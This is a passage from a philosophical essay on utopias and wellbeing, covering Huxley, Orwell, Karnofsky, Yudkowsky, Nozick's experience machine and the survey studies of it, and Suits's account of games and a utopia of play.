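An Epsilon, a member of the lowest caste in *Brave New World*, would stay in the World State even if its borders were open, because his makers have conditioned him to enjoy childishly simple work. His consent would show only that the conditioning had succeeded. Huxley wrote in his foreword that the subjects of a really efficient tyranny would need no coercion, "because they love their servitude". Mond's defence is that everybody goes through life inside a bottle, and any upbringing does shape what a child will want. Yet he also says that the bottles differ in size. Only someone who has learned to read *Othello* can choose between it and the feelies. Consent therefore means more when people have grown up able to understand and want the alternatives, and the World State would have to raise its children differently before it could claim their consent.

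Giving up art and science could still be a loss, even if well-educated adults chose to do it. The Savage quotes Shakespeare to argue that value does not depend only on what someone happens to prize, which an objective list theorist would accept. Mond answers that a happy, hard-working citizen can count as degraded only by some standard other than the State's, and a hedonist would agree with him. If the adults consented, nobody would have wronged them, but their lives might still be poorer than they could have been. They probably would not have to give up much, though. Modern audiences follow *Othello* without living in a society like the one it depicts, so a stable society could probably keep its old tragedies for some time, even if it produced few new ones.

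Once people are free to leave the crystal palace, the predictability of their lives is the least important objection to it. If a scientist could forecast everything a woman will do next year but told nobody and changed nothing, her year would go just as it would have without the forecast. Dostoevsky's clerk has a stronger complaint when he says the palace would be dull, because the answers are there for everyone to read. A benevolent adviser who already knew every answer might spoil life in the same way without coercing anyone. The inhabitants' consent does not remove this worry about losing discovery and surprise.

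### Orwell on Christmas and toothache

Many readers would still not want to live in the World State even if they were free to leave. That reaction counts against a society only if a good society would be less likely to provoke it, and George Orwell thought readers disliked nearly every happy society anyone had described. He argued this in *Can Socialists Be Happy?* (1943), which he published in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* under the pseudonym John Freeman.

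Orwell begins with Charles Dickens, who he thinks is almost alone among modern writers in making happiness convincing. The Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* are poor, and their son Tiny Tim is ill. They enjoy their Christmas dinner because for once they have enough to eat, and readers believe in their happiness because it is incomplete and comes only once a year.

Orwell thinks every description of permanent happiness has failed. H. G. Wells imagined a world without war, dirt, disease or overwork. Everyone wants to be rid of these things, but Orwell doubts that anybody wants to live in the hygienic garden suburb that remains. William Morris's *News from Nowhere* leaves him with an impression of "watery melancholy". He is more struck by Jonathan Swift's failure, because he considers Swift a great writer. He finds the early parts of *Gulliver's Travels* a devastating attack on human society,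 but thinks the wise horses Swift holds up for admiration at the end are dreary. They avoid fuss, feel no passion and seem rather glad to die. Preachers can terrify a congregation with the details of hell, but fall back on gold, jewels and hymns when they describe heaven. Voltaire describes a king and his mistress who do nothing but feast, hunt and make love, but Orwell thinks anyone would be sick of that life within weeks.

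Orwell concludes that people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot imagine it, except by contrast. This would explain why ideas of heaven change from age to age. People who were overworked and poor imagined endless rest and streets of gold. Medieval songs celebrated spring because it brought fresh meat, milk and green vegetables after months of salt pork in a smoky hut. He compares the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache. They take something that was valuable only because it was temporary and make it last for ever.

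Orwell still wanted to end poverty, and hoped for a world in which both Scrooge and Tiny Tim would be unthinkable. But he suggested that the real aim of socialism was human brotherhood, with happiness at most a by-product. He thought socialists should move in a broad direction without trying to foresee the details. He wrote that men had died in civil wars because they wanted people to love one another, not for central heating.

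Orwell's examples support his claim about describing happiness much more strongly than they support his more tentative one about imagining it. They do not show that people need misery to be happy. A man whose teeth have not hurt for ten years takes no pleasure in that, but he may be happy about other things. Mild discomfort can also provide enough contrast. A swimmer just out of a cold lake enjoys hot soup without ever having starved. Orwell evidently believed that brotherhood would still be worth having after everyone had stopped cheating and killing one another. If he was right, at least one good thing is more than relief from a bad one.

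### Why good worlds read badly

Orwell's explanation covers only why utopias sound dull. Holden Karnofsky argues in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that they also tend to sound homogeneous and alien, whatever their merits. His example is *Walden Two*, a novel about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest on music, chess and tennis. Most of its features individually sound to him like improvements on present life, but when he pictures the whole community, he sees fake smiles and people playing tennis half-heartedly while they wonder what it is all for.

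Utopias sound homogeneous because a writer who describes daily life in detail has to choose one way of living, which will appeal to only a small part of the population. Readers who imagine everyone living that way begin to suspect compulsion. Utopias also sound alien because readers miss things they value about their present lives but cannot easily name. Karnofsky thinks a description of the present day would have horrified most people a thousand years ago, although life has probably improved a great deal since then. Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test to detect this kind of attachment to the familiar.

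One remedy is to describe utopias in less detail. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a framework in which people could move between communities or found their own, and left them to decide what those communities would be like. Karnofsky asked several hundred people to rate descriptions of various utopias, and none averaged as high as four out of five. The most popular let people do whatever they wanted as long as they did not interfere with anyone else. Its description also promised wealth, fulfilment and strong friendships, so its score does not measure the appeal of freedom alone, though a version without those promises still came third. Karnofsky finds that the drawback of such abstract utopias is that nobody can picture them.

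Dullness has more to do with how stories work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, points out in *Serious Stories* (2009) that novelists learn from manuals to end every scene in disaster, though nobody would recommend living that way. Most people are rarely in mortal danger and do not find their lives emptier for it. He adds that stories have to exaggerate to affect a reader, and that intense pain is easier to produce than intense pleasure. Perhaps the great stories are tragedies because happiness affects readers too weakly.

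Yudkowsky gives the reaction some weight. Stories in which everything goes right are painful to read, and he wonders whether a life like that would be painful too. He suggests that such stories may be missing striving rather than pain, and that someone could test this. In response to Orwell's point about contrast, he says he has never heard that people born unable to feel pain find mild pleasures unbearable. That is only an impression, and bodily pain is just one kind of suffering. He prefers a world that still has broken legs and broken hearts but "no broken people", though he admits he may favour it only because it is closer to the world he knows.

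Yudkowsky thinks we should expect some discomfort from a better world. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), he imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the present. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky then tried to invent a better world that would offend him personally. He believed in science as public knowledge, so he imagined a world without textbooks, where discussing science openly was as rude as giving away the end of a film. He later began to think that this might be a good idea, because people would have the fun of finding things out for themselves.

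This doesn't mean that a shocking future is likely to be good. Yudkowsky calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non sequiturs, and most possible changes to society would make it worse. But if a much better society and a much worse one would both shock us, our shock is weak evidence of which one we are looking at.

### What survives a retelling

We can separate judgements of value from the effects of storytelling by imagining *Brave New World* told differently. Huxley could have followed a low-caste worker who finishes an easy shift and goes dancing with friends she has known all her life. He could have shown citizens living in a hundred different ways and given readers time to get used to them. Much of the dullness, sameness and strangeness might disappear. But most readers would still object to planners who fit embryos for a life of simple work or lock up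 books. They condemn real governments for similar things, so their objection does not come just from Huxley's skill. That objection is good evidence against force and conditioning, but not against security or happiness.

Boredom is harder to interpret. A novel about forty years of contented marriage would be hard to sell, but the couple need not be bored, so being dull to read about is poor evidence that a life is dull to live. Still, readers may be bored because the characters have nothing to attempt. A writer could test this using Yudkowsky's distinction between striving and pain, by setting a story in a secure society where people try difficult things and often fail, but nobody suffers much. Many stories about sport are already rather like this, and readers enjoy them. That suggests readers miss striving more than misery, although what holds their attention need not be what makes a life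 good.

The Savage's contempt for the monthly dose of adrenalin is harder to explain away. He objects that the patient feels fear and rage without facing any danger, and a better drug would not change that. Dullness cannot be the reason, because the treatment is as thrilling as murder. Its strangeness may be part of the reason, but people queue to ride ghost trains, which are strange too.

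## The experience machine: having the experiences without doing the things

Huxley's adrenalin treatment copies the experience of danger for people who are perfectly safe. In *The Experience Machine*, a few paragraphs of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagines a device that could copy any experience. Neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to herself to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. Businesses have studied the lives of many other people, so she can choose from a large library of experiences. Every two years she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years' worth. Inside, she doesn't know she is in a tank. Anyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside and look after them. Nozick asks whether she should plug in for life.

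He expected readers to refuse, and suggested three reasons:

1. People want to do certain things, not just to have the experience of doing them. Often they want the experience only because they want to do the thing.
2. People want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick thinks that someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, neither kind nor cruel. He calls such a person "an indeterminate blob", and plugging in "a kind of suicide".
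3. The machine confines people to a world no deeper than human beings can construct, and many want to stay open to something deeper. This, he thought, is why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a route to that deeper reality.

Nozick went on to imagine two more machines to supply what the experience machine lacks, though summaries of the passage usually leave them out. A *transformation machine* would make people into whatever sort of person they wished to be, as long as they remained themselves. A timid man could become brave before plugging into the experience machine. Nozick thought that surely nobody would use the two machines this way, so something must matter besides a person's experiences and character. He suggested that people may want to make a difference, so he added a *result machine*, which produces in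 the world any result its user would have produced and contributes the user's share to any joint project.

Suppose a woman wants to clean up a polluted river. The experience machine would make her see clear water while the real river stayed polluted. The result machine would clean the river itself, so fish would return, people downstream could drink from it, and nobody would be under any illusion. If she still felt that she had missed something, it could only be doing the cleaning herself.

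This makes the result machine the closest of the three to a world where outcomes arrive without effort. The benefits of such a world would be real, since diseases would be cured and houses built. Nozick wrote that the most disturbing thing about all these machines is "their living of our lives for us". He suggested, without developing the idea, that perhaps people want to live (an active verb, he noted) in contact with reality.

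### The argument against hedonism

Nozick's passage comes from a discussion of how people may treat animals, but philosophers have mostly used it against hedonism. He returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), where friendly beings from another galaxy provide it and people enter for the rest of their lives. There he asked whether plugging in would be the very best life, or tie for best. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, states the argument as follows:

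1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for a person.
3. Therefore hedonism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a hedonist has to reject one of them. The argument applies equally to any other theory on which only how a life feels from the inside can make it go well or badly.

Premise 1 is about what is good for people, whereas Nozick's famous question is about what they would choose. Bramble thinks Nozick asks the question only to help readers see that the premise is true. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Lorenzo Buscicchi prefers a version of the argument in which most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is good for them. That version depends on what most people care about, so surveys could undermine it. Bramble's version is less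 exposed to surveys, but it gives readers who don't find premise 1 obvious no reason to accept it.

On a simple preference theory, the tank would not give most people what they want, because they want to live in the real world. But the theory also implies that the tank would be the best place for the minority who would like to plug in. Nozick rejected this implication. In 1989 he wrote that connection with reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that people desire it because it is important.

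Nozick also gave an example without any machinery. Parents would not want their son to have a happy life that depended on lies he never discovered. Critics praise his paintings but snigger about them in private, his apparently faithful wife has affairs, and his children secretly detest him. Few people would call this a wonderful life, even though he feels just as he would if the praise and love were real.

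### The hedonist's replies

People may refuse to plug into the experience machine because they distrust it, rather than because they value reality. The machine could break down, fanatics could storm the building, or the operators could turn cruel, and a hedonist has as much reason as anyone to fear being helpless in a tank when that happens. Bramble answers that we can set aside whether we would plug in and ask whether a life in the machine was best for a stranger, given that nothing ever went wrong. He thinks most people would still say no.

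People may also refuse because they are attached to the lives they have. Plugging in means giving up a home, a job and everyone they know, and the status quo bias that Bostrom and Ord described would make them reluctant even if the new life were better. Bramble replies that Nozick can accept that this partly explains the refusal, because Nozick's argument is about what is best for people. But Bramble admits that the same fear or attachment might affect people's judgements about what is best.

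Bramble describes two versions of a more ambitious reply, which tries to explain why people would care about reality even if it had no final value. Matthew Silverstein argues that judgements about wellbeing tend to follow desires, and that people acquire a strong desire to keep track of reality because those who have it usually end up happier. Roger Crisp argues from evolution that early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and that those who thought accomplishment mattered in itself probably made better hunters, who got more food and higher status. On either account, caring about reality is a useful habit that we should expect people to have whether or not hedonism is true.

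Bramble asks which judgements about wellbeing would survive this kind of argument. This is a serious question for hedonists, because evolution presumably also shaped people's liking for pleasure and their belief that it is good. If a useful origin discredits a belief, it may discredit that one too. He also says he finds premise 1 highly intuitive although he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake, so his judgement does not seem to come from such a desire. The habit reply gives hedonists a reason to put less weight on people's refusal, but does not support the claim that reality is worthless.

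Fred Feldman defends hedonism differently, by denying premise 2. On his version, a pleasure adds more to a life when the person takes it in something true, so pleasures in the tank may count for less. He still calls the view hedonism, but it implies that two people could feel exactly the same throughout their lives and yet differ in wellbeing, which Bentham would have rejected.

### What people choose when the story changes

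Felipe De Brigard tested the attachment reply by asking people whether they would leave an experience machine, instead of whether they would enter one. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010) challenged the assumption that people refuse to plug in because they value reality over virtual experience. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy to imagine that a man comes to the door, explains that their whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether they would like him to unplug them.

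De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already living in an experience machine and could choose to leave. He varied the real life that awaited them, with 24 students for each version. When he told them nothing about that life, 54 per cent chose reality. The share was 13 per cent when they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. He concluded that people value the life they are used to, even if it is virtual.

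Writers quote the prison result most often, but it is the least informative, because almost anyone would avoid prison, including people who think reality matters a great deal. The gap between 54 and 50 per cent amounts to one student in a group of 24. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the reversal makes the machine the status quo, so the bias towards the status quo remains but now favours staying in. Given that bias, the 54 per cent is rather impressive. About half the students would have left everything they had ever known for a real life they knew nothing about, although someone who cared only about pleasure and familiarity would have stayed.

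Dan Weijers tried to write a version of the thought experiment that favoured neither side. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven stories each. Nozick's original was the baseline, and 66 of the 79 students who read it (84 per cent) refused to plug in. When Weijers asked why, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that rejected some part of the story, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction.

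Weijers's fairest version of the thought experiment concerns a stranger, Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers told students to assume that the machine always works and to ignore the effects on Boris's family and friends, then asked what would be best for Boris. About 45 per cent of the 77 students chose reality. Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters.

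Refusal therefore fell by nearly 40 percentage points, but attachment to the status quo may explain little of that. In the 2012 survey, once the question was about a stranger, splitting Boris's life into halves seems to have made hardly any difference. In a 2011 round, the same change had lowered the share choosing reality from 52 to 40 per cent, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People may be more willing to recommend a pleasant illusion to a stranger than to accept one themselves, perhaps because they judge a stranger's interests more coolly, as Weijers hoped, or because they care less about whether the stranger's life is good in ways other than being happy.

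Weijers (2018) found that other people matter more than the earlier surveys had allowed for. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, 140 Americans recruited online considered a private machine that would give them enhanced imitations of their favourite people, and 58 per cent refused it. Weijers told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would have no further contact with them anywhere. Of this group, 32 per cent refused. He asked both groups what would be best for themselves, so much of what they valued in reality seems to have been the company they would otherwise lose.

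Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 71 per cent of their participants refused a machine, but only 47 per cent refused the pill. The pill alters how people feel without altering what they perceive. A man who takes it still goes to his real job and comes home to his real wife, though he may feel delighted when he ought to be worried. People who value contact with reality have less to lose from the pill, so they should be more willing to take it. The lower rate of refusal therefore need not mean that tanks and electrodes had been putting people off the machine.

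### How much weight reality carries

Participants could choose the machine for Boris without being hedonists. Weijers had made its experiences "vastly more enjoyable and varied" than real ones, so they might have valued reality but thought this much pleasure was worth more. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of the 81 people he asked online, 73 (just over 90 per cent) said that Boris should choose the real life.

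*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) named a flaw in this result. When the two lives are equally happy, choosing the real one means giving up no happiness, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it, just as a person who thinks a lottery ticket almost worthless should still accept one as a gift. Rowland also gave participants no way to answer that the two lives were equally good. His partial defence is that he asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. Most said, in some form, that reality matters in itself.

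Philosophers cannot settle the debate over the experience machine by claiming better judgement than other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which Guido Löhr presented several versions of the thought experiment to philosophers and non-philosophers. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent. Among participants who preferred reality, 46 per cent of philosophers misread or resisted some part of the story, compared with 39 per cent of non-philosophers.

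Nozick's case can no longer pass for a quick refutation of hedonism, because these experiments show that many people would trade reality for enough pleasure, at least on a stranger's behalf. But opponents of hedonism only need to show that reality has some weight, not that it outweighs any amount of pleasure. Hedonists hold that it has none, so that the deceived painter's life is exactly as good for him as it would be if his family loved him. Very few people seem to believe that when they consider it directly. The best defence left to hedonists is that this near-agreement comes from a useful habit. That is possible, but accepting it means giving up a widely shared judgement because of a speculative account of its origins. Nozick's argument therefore still counts against hedonism, though not decisively.

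Inglis (2021) asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives constant pleasure, something like the high from heroin, without simulating a world. Only 5.3 per cent thought this a good future that people should try to bring about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some may have thought such a life boring or found its bliss disgusting, and that a question about everybody may invite moral judgements as well as judgements about wellbeing. Even so, hedonists should find the figure uncomfortable, since they have no objection to such a future if the pleasure is as good and lasting as Inglis stipulated.

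### Reality, company and action

Nozick's experience machine takes away several things, and a secure future might take away only some of them. In 1989 Nozick considered a version in which everyone shares one coordinated illusion. He thought this less objectionable than a private illusion, but still objectionable. Friends who met there would be real friends who really laughed at each other's jokes, and only their surroundings would be simulated. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points out that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life already find meaning in simulated experiences. But those users often meet other living people there, so their contentment is better evidence that the scenery matters little than that anyone could do without real company.

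Real relationships have the clearest support of the goods in Nozick's list. The deceived painter lacks them, and Weijers's participants became much less attached to reality when their friends had left it. Contact with the physical world for its own sake has less support. Some people want it, like the students who would have left De Brigard's machine for an unknown life, though they may also have hoped to find real people outside.

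Action is harder to judge, because people could do some things even in a tank. Nozick thought that nobody in the machine would really choose anything. Bramble replies that it could offer its users options and respond to their choices instead of giving them a fixed series of experiences. A mathematician in such a tank could really prove a theorem, and a musician could compose a song. They would fail to act only if the machine supplied the proof or the song, along with the feeling of having thought of it.

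Researchers have hardly tested how much people care about actually doing things. Weijers changed one relevant detail between his surveys. In 2011 he wrote that people in the machine still made their own decisions, and in 2012 that it only felt as if they did. With the first wording, 40 per cent of respondents chose reality for Boris, compared with 45 per cent with the second, a difference that could be due to chance. None of these experiments used the result machine, although it isolates the value of acting better than the tank does.

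The case for acting oneself therefore rests mostly on examples, and they point in different directions. A surgeon who kept the result machine switched off so that she could cure her patients herself would be monstrous, because what matters in surgery is that the patients recover. A man who used it to produce a finished crossword would gain nothing, because the point of a crossword is to solve it. The woman by the river is somewhere between them. She wants to clean the river herself, but while she hauls out rubbish by hand, people downstream go on drinking dirty water.

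## A world with only games left to play: Suits on difficulty and achievement

If everyone owned one of Nozick's result machines, the machines would clean every dirty river before anyone could do it by hand. The philosopher Bernard Suits imagined such a world in *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978). Its inhabitants control their machines by thought, and whatever they want appears at once. Suits argued that they would have nothing left to do except play games, and he thought that such a life was the ideal of human existence.

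The book is a comic dialogue. Its hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ants store food, and then starves. Suits's Grasshopper could save himself by working but refuses on principle. He explains to his disciples what games are and why they matter so much.

### What counts as a game

Suits offered a definition of games, which Ludwig Wittgenstein had used as his main example of a concept that nobody can define. Wittgenstein thought that chess, football and other games had only a family resemblance. In *Games and the Good* (2006), by Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, Hurka uses golf to explain the three parts of Suits's definition.

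A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole, a goal she could describe to someone who had never heard of golf. Suits calls this the *prelusory goal*, from the Latin *ludus*, meaning play. The most efficient way to reach it would be to carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in, but the *constitutive rules* forbid this and require her to use clubs. Within those rules, she still tries to take as few strokes as she can. She accepts the rules because she wants to play golf, which would not exist without them. Suits calls this acceptance the *lusory attitude*. A farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine also uses inefficient means, but he would gladly switch to a machine, so he lacks this attitude and is not playing a game. Suits's short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

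This explains why nobody can win by cheating. A golfer who drops the ball into the hole by hand reaches the prelusory goal but does not win, because she has stopped playing golf. In a passage quoted in The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026), Suits adds that a cheat may still get the money, but has then replaced the aim of winning with that of getting richer.

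Suits does not require players to love the game. A professional who plays golf only for money is still playing golf, since he accepts the rules to play and get paid. But nobody in Suits's Utopia needs money, so all its golfers would be amateurs. Hurka concludes that they would accept the rules partly because the rules make golf hard.

Many activities that people rarely call games fit the definition if people choose the harder way for its own sake. Bradford gives the examples of climbing a mountain and baking bread at home.

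### How everything becomes a game

Suits's argument starts from ordinary work, which he calls prudent. People give up something good, such as leisure, to get something better, such as survival. They also try to arrange their lives so that they need to make fewer of these sacrifices. Suits put this more bluntly in a later article, writing "We work so that we won't have to work" (quoted in Yorke, 2019, *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*). The ideal of prudence is therefore "its own extinction", just as doctors who practise preventive medicine hope for a day when nobody falls ill.

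Suits then supposes that people have succeeded. Machines supply every material want, so nobody needs to farm, build or trade. A perfected psychology has cured all mental disturbance and settled all quarrels, and no harm can come to anyone, so nobody needs help. People already know everything they can know, so nobody needs to do research. Anyone who wants to make an effort at something has to choose an obstacle they could have avoided, and they are then playing a game.

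A life of games could include carpentry and science as well as golf and cards. One of Suits's utopians builds houses by carpentry because this takes more skill than ordering them by telepathy. Another could do scientific research without looking up the answers. They do what carpenters and scientists do now, but they have given themselves what Bostrom calls an artificial purpose. Yorke calls such activities games by default, as opposed to games by design, such as chess, which were invented as games.

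Moral effort is harder to turn into a game. Suits first says that good deeds would be impossible in Utopia, because nobody would need them, and later that morality might survive as sportsmanship. In *Return of the Grasshopper*, a sequel published after his death, he adds that cheats would be thieves, because they take the time and effort that others have put into a game. Spoilsports, who refuse to play it properly, would be "lusory murderers". If these were the worst crimes people could commit, life would require very little moral effort.

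Suits concluded that games are what all other activity is for. He took the ideal of existence to be whatever justifies everything else and needs no justification itself. But his argument shows at most that people who need nothing can make an effort only by playing games. They could still talk with friends or swim in a warm sea, and neither involves an unnecessary obstacle. Hurka admires Suits's definition of games but is not persuaded that they are the supreme good, and thinks many other activities have comparable value.

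Suits also tried to exclude art from his utopia, because he thought it draws on hopes, fears and failures that utopians no longer have. Mustapha Mond gives much the same reason why nobody in the World State could write a tragedy. Archer and Wildman, in *Playing with Art in Suits' Utopia*, reply that some games are themselves artworks and others require players to engage with art, so utopians who played them would still have art. Suits also overlooked that people who lose games have disappointments to write about.

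### The Grasshopper's vision

At the end of the book, the Grasshopper describes a vision in which the carpenters and scientists of Utopia decide that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than those built by machines, and that scientific problems solved long ago still need solving. They turn other people against the computers, which they finally outlaw. In time, everyone believes that carpentry and research are necessary for survival. The Grasshopper says that if somebody could convince these people they had been playing games all along, they would feel that their lives had been nothing and might vanish.

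Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020) calls this "a choice between delusion and oblivion". It describes the work of Deborah Vossen, who looks for a third possibility in being in the zone, or completely absorbed in what one is doing.

The vision may also describe the reader's own life. The Grasshopper claims that everyone alive, carpenters included, is already playing elaborate games while believing that they are going about their ordinary affairs. This is hard to accept, because games involve unnecessary obstacles, and a family living under a leaking roof would not call the carpenter's repairs unnecessary.

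Suits invented the vision, as Huxley invented the Cyprus colony, so it is not evidence of how people would behave. Many people today put effort into things they know are unnecessary. People who bake at home know they could buy bread, and this doesn't make them despair. But most of them also have jobs or families that need them, and a woman may enjoy a pointless climb partly because she does useful things during the rest of the week.

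Suits's utopians despair because they assume that nothing in a game has real value. *The Grasshopper's Error* (2015) rejects this and argues that the best life is one played as a game, specifically an open-ended, role-playing game with other games nested inside it. This argument opposes both Hurka and the challenge in Suits's own book. Anyone who lived that way would have no reason to vanish on learning that they were playing a game. The disagreement depends on whether overcoming an unnecessary obstacle is worth anything in itself.

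### What makes a hard win worth having

Hurka gives two arguments that difficult activities are good as such. First, people rank starting a successful business as a greater achievement than making a single sale, and the main reason seems to be that it is harder. Second, people in Nozick's experience machine lack both knowledge and achievement, which Hurka regards as two halves of one good he calls "rational connection to reality". Knowledge involves a person's mind fitting the world, while achievement involves her making the world fit her mind by more than luck.

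He thinks knowledge is better when general principles explain many particular facts, so understanding a law of physics is better than knowing how many grains of sand lie on each of seven beaches. In the same way, he thinks an achievement is better when it involves more goals organised as means to a single end. He offers a measure of this, which he admits is artificial. Each goal a person achieves scores one point, plus one more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it.

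Suppose a chess player wins by carrying out a plan. To checkmate her opponent, she has to strip his king of its defenders and bring her queen within reach. She removes the defenders by luring away a knight and breaking up the pawns, and she brings in the queen by clearing a diagonal and gaining a move by threatening a rook. If each goal scores one point plus one for every goal that led to it, these four preliminary goals score one each, the two goals they serve score three each, and checkmate scores seven. The total is 17, whereas seven unconnected successes, such as finding seven lost pens, would score only seven.

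A win at tic-tac-toe, or noughts and crosses, has much less structure. The winner takes a corner, which lets her make two threats at once and then complete a line. This chain scores three, two and one points, for a total of six. A real game of chess contains many plans like the one above, so the true gap is much wider than 17 to six. Hurka would also award extra value for variety, for precision and for grasping a great deal at once, as a chess player does when she takes in the whole board. He suggests that people may deny significant value to achievements whose steps are all of one repetitive type, and tic-tac-toe players only mark squares. Yorke (2018) observes in *Bernard Suits on capacities* that one simple strategy is enough to master the game, so it tests few important human abilities. Hurka defends the value only of good games, which are neither trivial nor impossibly hard.

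On this measure, a player whose plan fails at the last move still has ten of the 17 points, because the checkmate is the only goal the player missed. Bradford's theory gave the climber who turned back below the summit some credit for her effort, and Hurka can give her credit for the smaller goals she reached on the way.

Aristotle would have objected to this approach, because he held that when an activity aims at a product, the product is better than the activity. On that view, golf can be worth no more than a ball in a hole. Hurka replies that an activity's value can lie entirely in how a person reaches the goal, even if the goal is trivial. He finds the same idea in Marx, who expected people to go on producing things for the sake of the work after scarcity had ended. Wolf's discussion of Sisyphus also fits Hurka's view. A won game of chess is as useless as a stone at the top of a hill,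 so if chess is the better way to spend a life, it must be because rolling a stone is so mechanical.

Hurka's measure has weaknesses. The score depends on how finely somebody divides a plan into goals, so a tax return with enough nested forms could score higher than a good short poem. The measure also leaves out brute strength, and Hurka admits he is unsure why people admire the physical side of weightlifting but not of pie-eating contests.

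Bradford's account deals more easily with weightlifting, because she takes difficulty to be a matter of effort. She was once Hurka's student, and he credits her as the first to connect the value of games with the details of Suits's definition. Their accounts differ when a grandmaster beats a weak player while thinking about dinner. The grandmaster's play may be intricate enough to rate highly on Hurka's account, but it took so little effort that Bradford would hardly count it as an achievement. On Bradford's account, a nine-year-old girl who wins her first game after an hour of hard thought has achieved more, provided she won through her own competence rather than her opponent's carelessness. I would not want to give up either judgement, since the girl's parents have good reason to be proud of her and spectators have good reason to prefer watching the grandmaster.

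If achievement depends on effort, people in a world without necessary work could never run out of achievements, because they could always make a simple task more exhausting. But if it depends on complexity, they would need good games to provide that complexity.

Hurka adds a second source of value. He thinks that loving a good thing for what makes it good is a further good, as being glad of a friend's happiness is. Golfers who accept the rules because the rules make golf hard love difficulty for its own sake, so they gain this second good too. Hurka's example is Pete Rose, a baseball player whom people disliked for how far he would go to win. Late in a World Series game in 1975, Rose told the other team's coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. Rose's team lost, and he said much the same afterwards.

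### Play before achievement

Tasioulas reverses Hurka's order of explanation. As Michael Ridge explains in *Games and the Good Life*, Tasioulas thinks an achievement in a game has value only because there was already something good about playing it, usually play itself.

The example of a family who play charades badly, without keeping score, seems to support Tasioulas. He can say that the playing was good in itself, whereas Hurka can find little value in it apart from pleasure and company, since bad charades is not much of an achievement. Hurka's view seems to gain support from aHypothetical chess professional who has come to hate the game but wins a championship for the money. Her win looks like a considerable achievement, although she was not playing in Tasioulas's sense.

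Ridge rejects both orders of explanation in favour of what he calls a "variable priority" view. Play sometimes gives an achievement at least part of its value. In other cases the achievement has value of its own and gives people a further reason to value the play, which is still good for its own sake. He also argues that Hurka and Tasioulas both confuse achievement with excellence. Somebody who is bad at a game by any objective standard can still achieve something in it, as an uncle does when he finally guesses a charade after years of failure. Ridge's view is less simple than one with a single foundation, but it lets him accept what seems right about both the charades and the championship.

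His view also makes Suits's Utopia more attractive. If play has final value whether or not it is difficult, utopians who are tired of hard games can go on playing easy ones together.

### Yorke's dilemma

Even if every good game is worth playing, games alone might not be enough for people, as Suits himself worried. The Grasshopper warns of an "endless and endlessly boring summer" and urges people to start inventing wonderful new games now, much as ants store food for the winter. He is more hopeful about Alexander the Great, who supposedly had no worlds left to conquer. Alexander could have given everything back and started again, as chess players do when they reset the board.

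Yorke doubts that games can do what Suits asks of them. Rust (2024) presents Yorke's challenge as a dilemma in *The intelligibility and adequacy of late-stage utopian games*. If the games of Utopia are like ours, they cannot make an endless life bearable. If they are very different, we don't know what they are like, so a life of playing them cannot be an ideal for us.

Yorke supports the first half by going through the games we have. Tic-tac-toe has a known solution, and Snakes and Ladders gives players nothing to decide. Chess might be no better for people with unlimited time to study it and computers that could calculate every best move. Yorke excludes boxing because nobody in Utopia can be harmed. He also excludes the board game Diplomacy because it requires players to lie to their allies. Poker fails because nobody has anything to stake. He thinks games by default, such as carpentry,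 cannot be enough either, because if they were, Suits would have had no reason to ask for new games.

For the second half, Yorke relies partly on Suits, who predicted that utopians would look back on figures such as Naismith, the inventor of basketball, with "indulgent condescension". Yorke agrees that the gap would be wide. Cavemen who threw rocks for fun could not have designed games for people today, and we know just as little about what would amuse someone who has never needed anything.

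The philosopher John Danaher argued on his blog, *Philosophical Disquisitions* (2018), that Yorke had excluded too many games. Boxing would be less objectionable if doctors could repair any injury, and deception in Diplomacy is not really lying, because no player expects the truth. Players can enjoy a game until it bores them and then take up another. Danaher also pointed out that human players may be unable to grasp a machine's solution to a game. People still play chess, although computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s.

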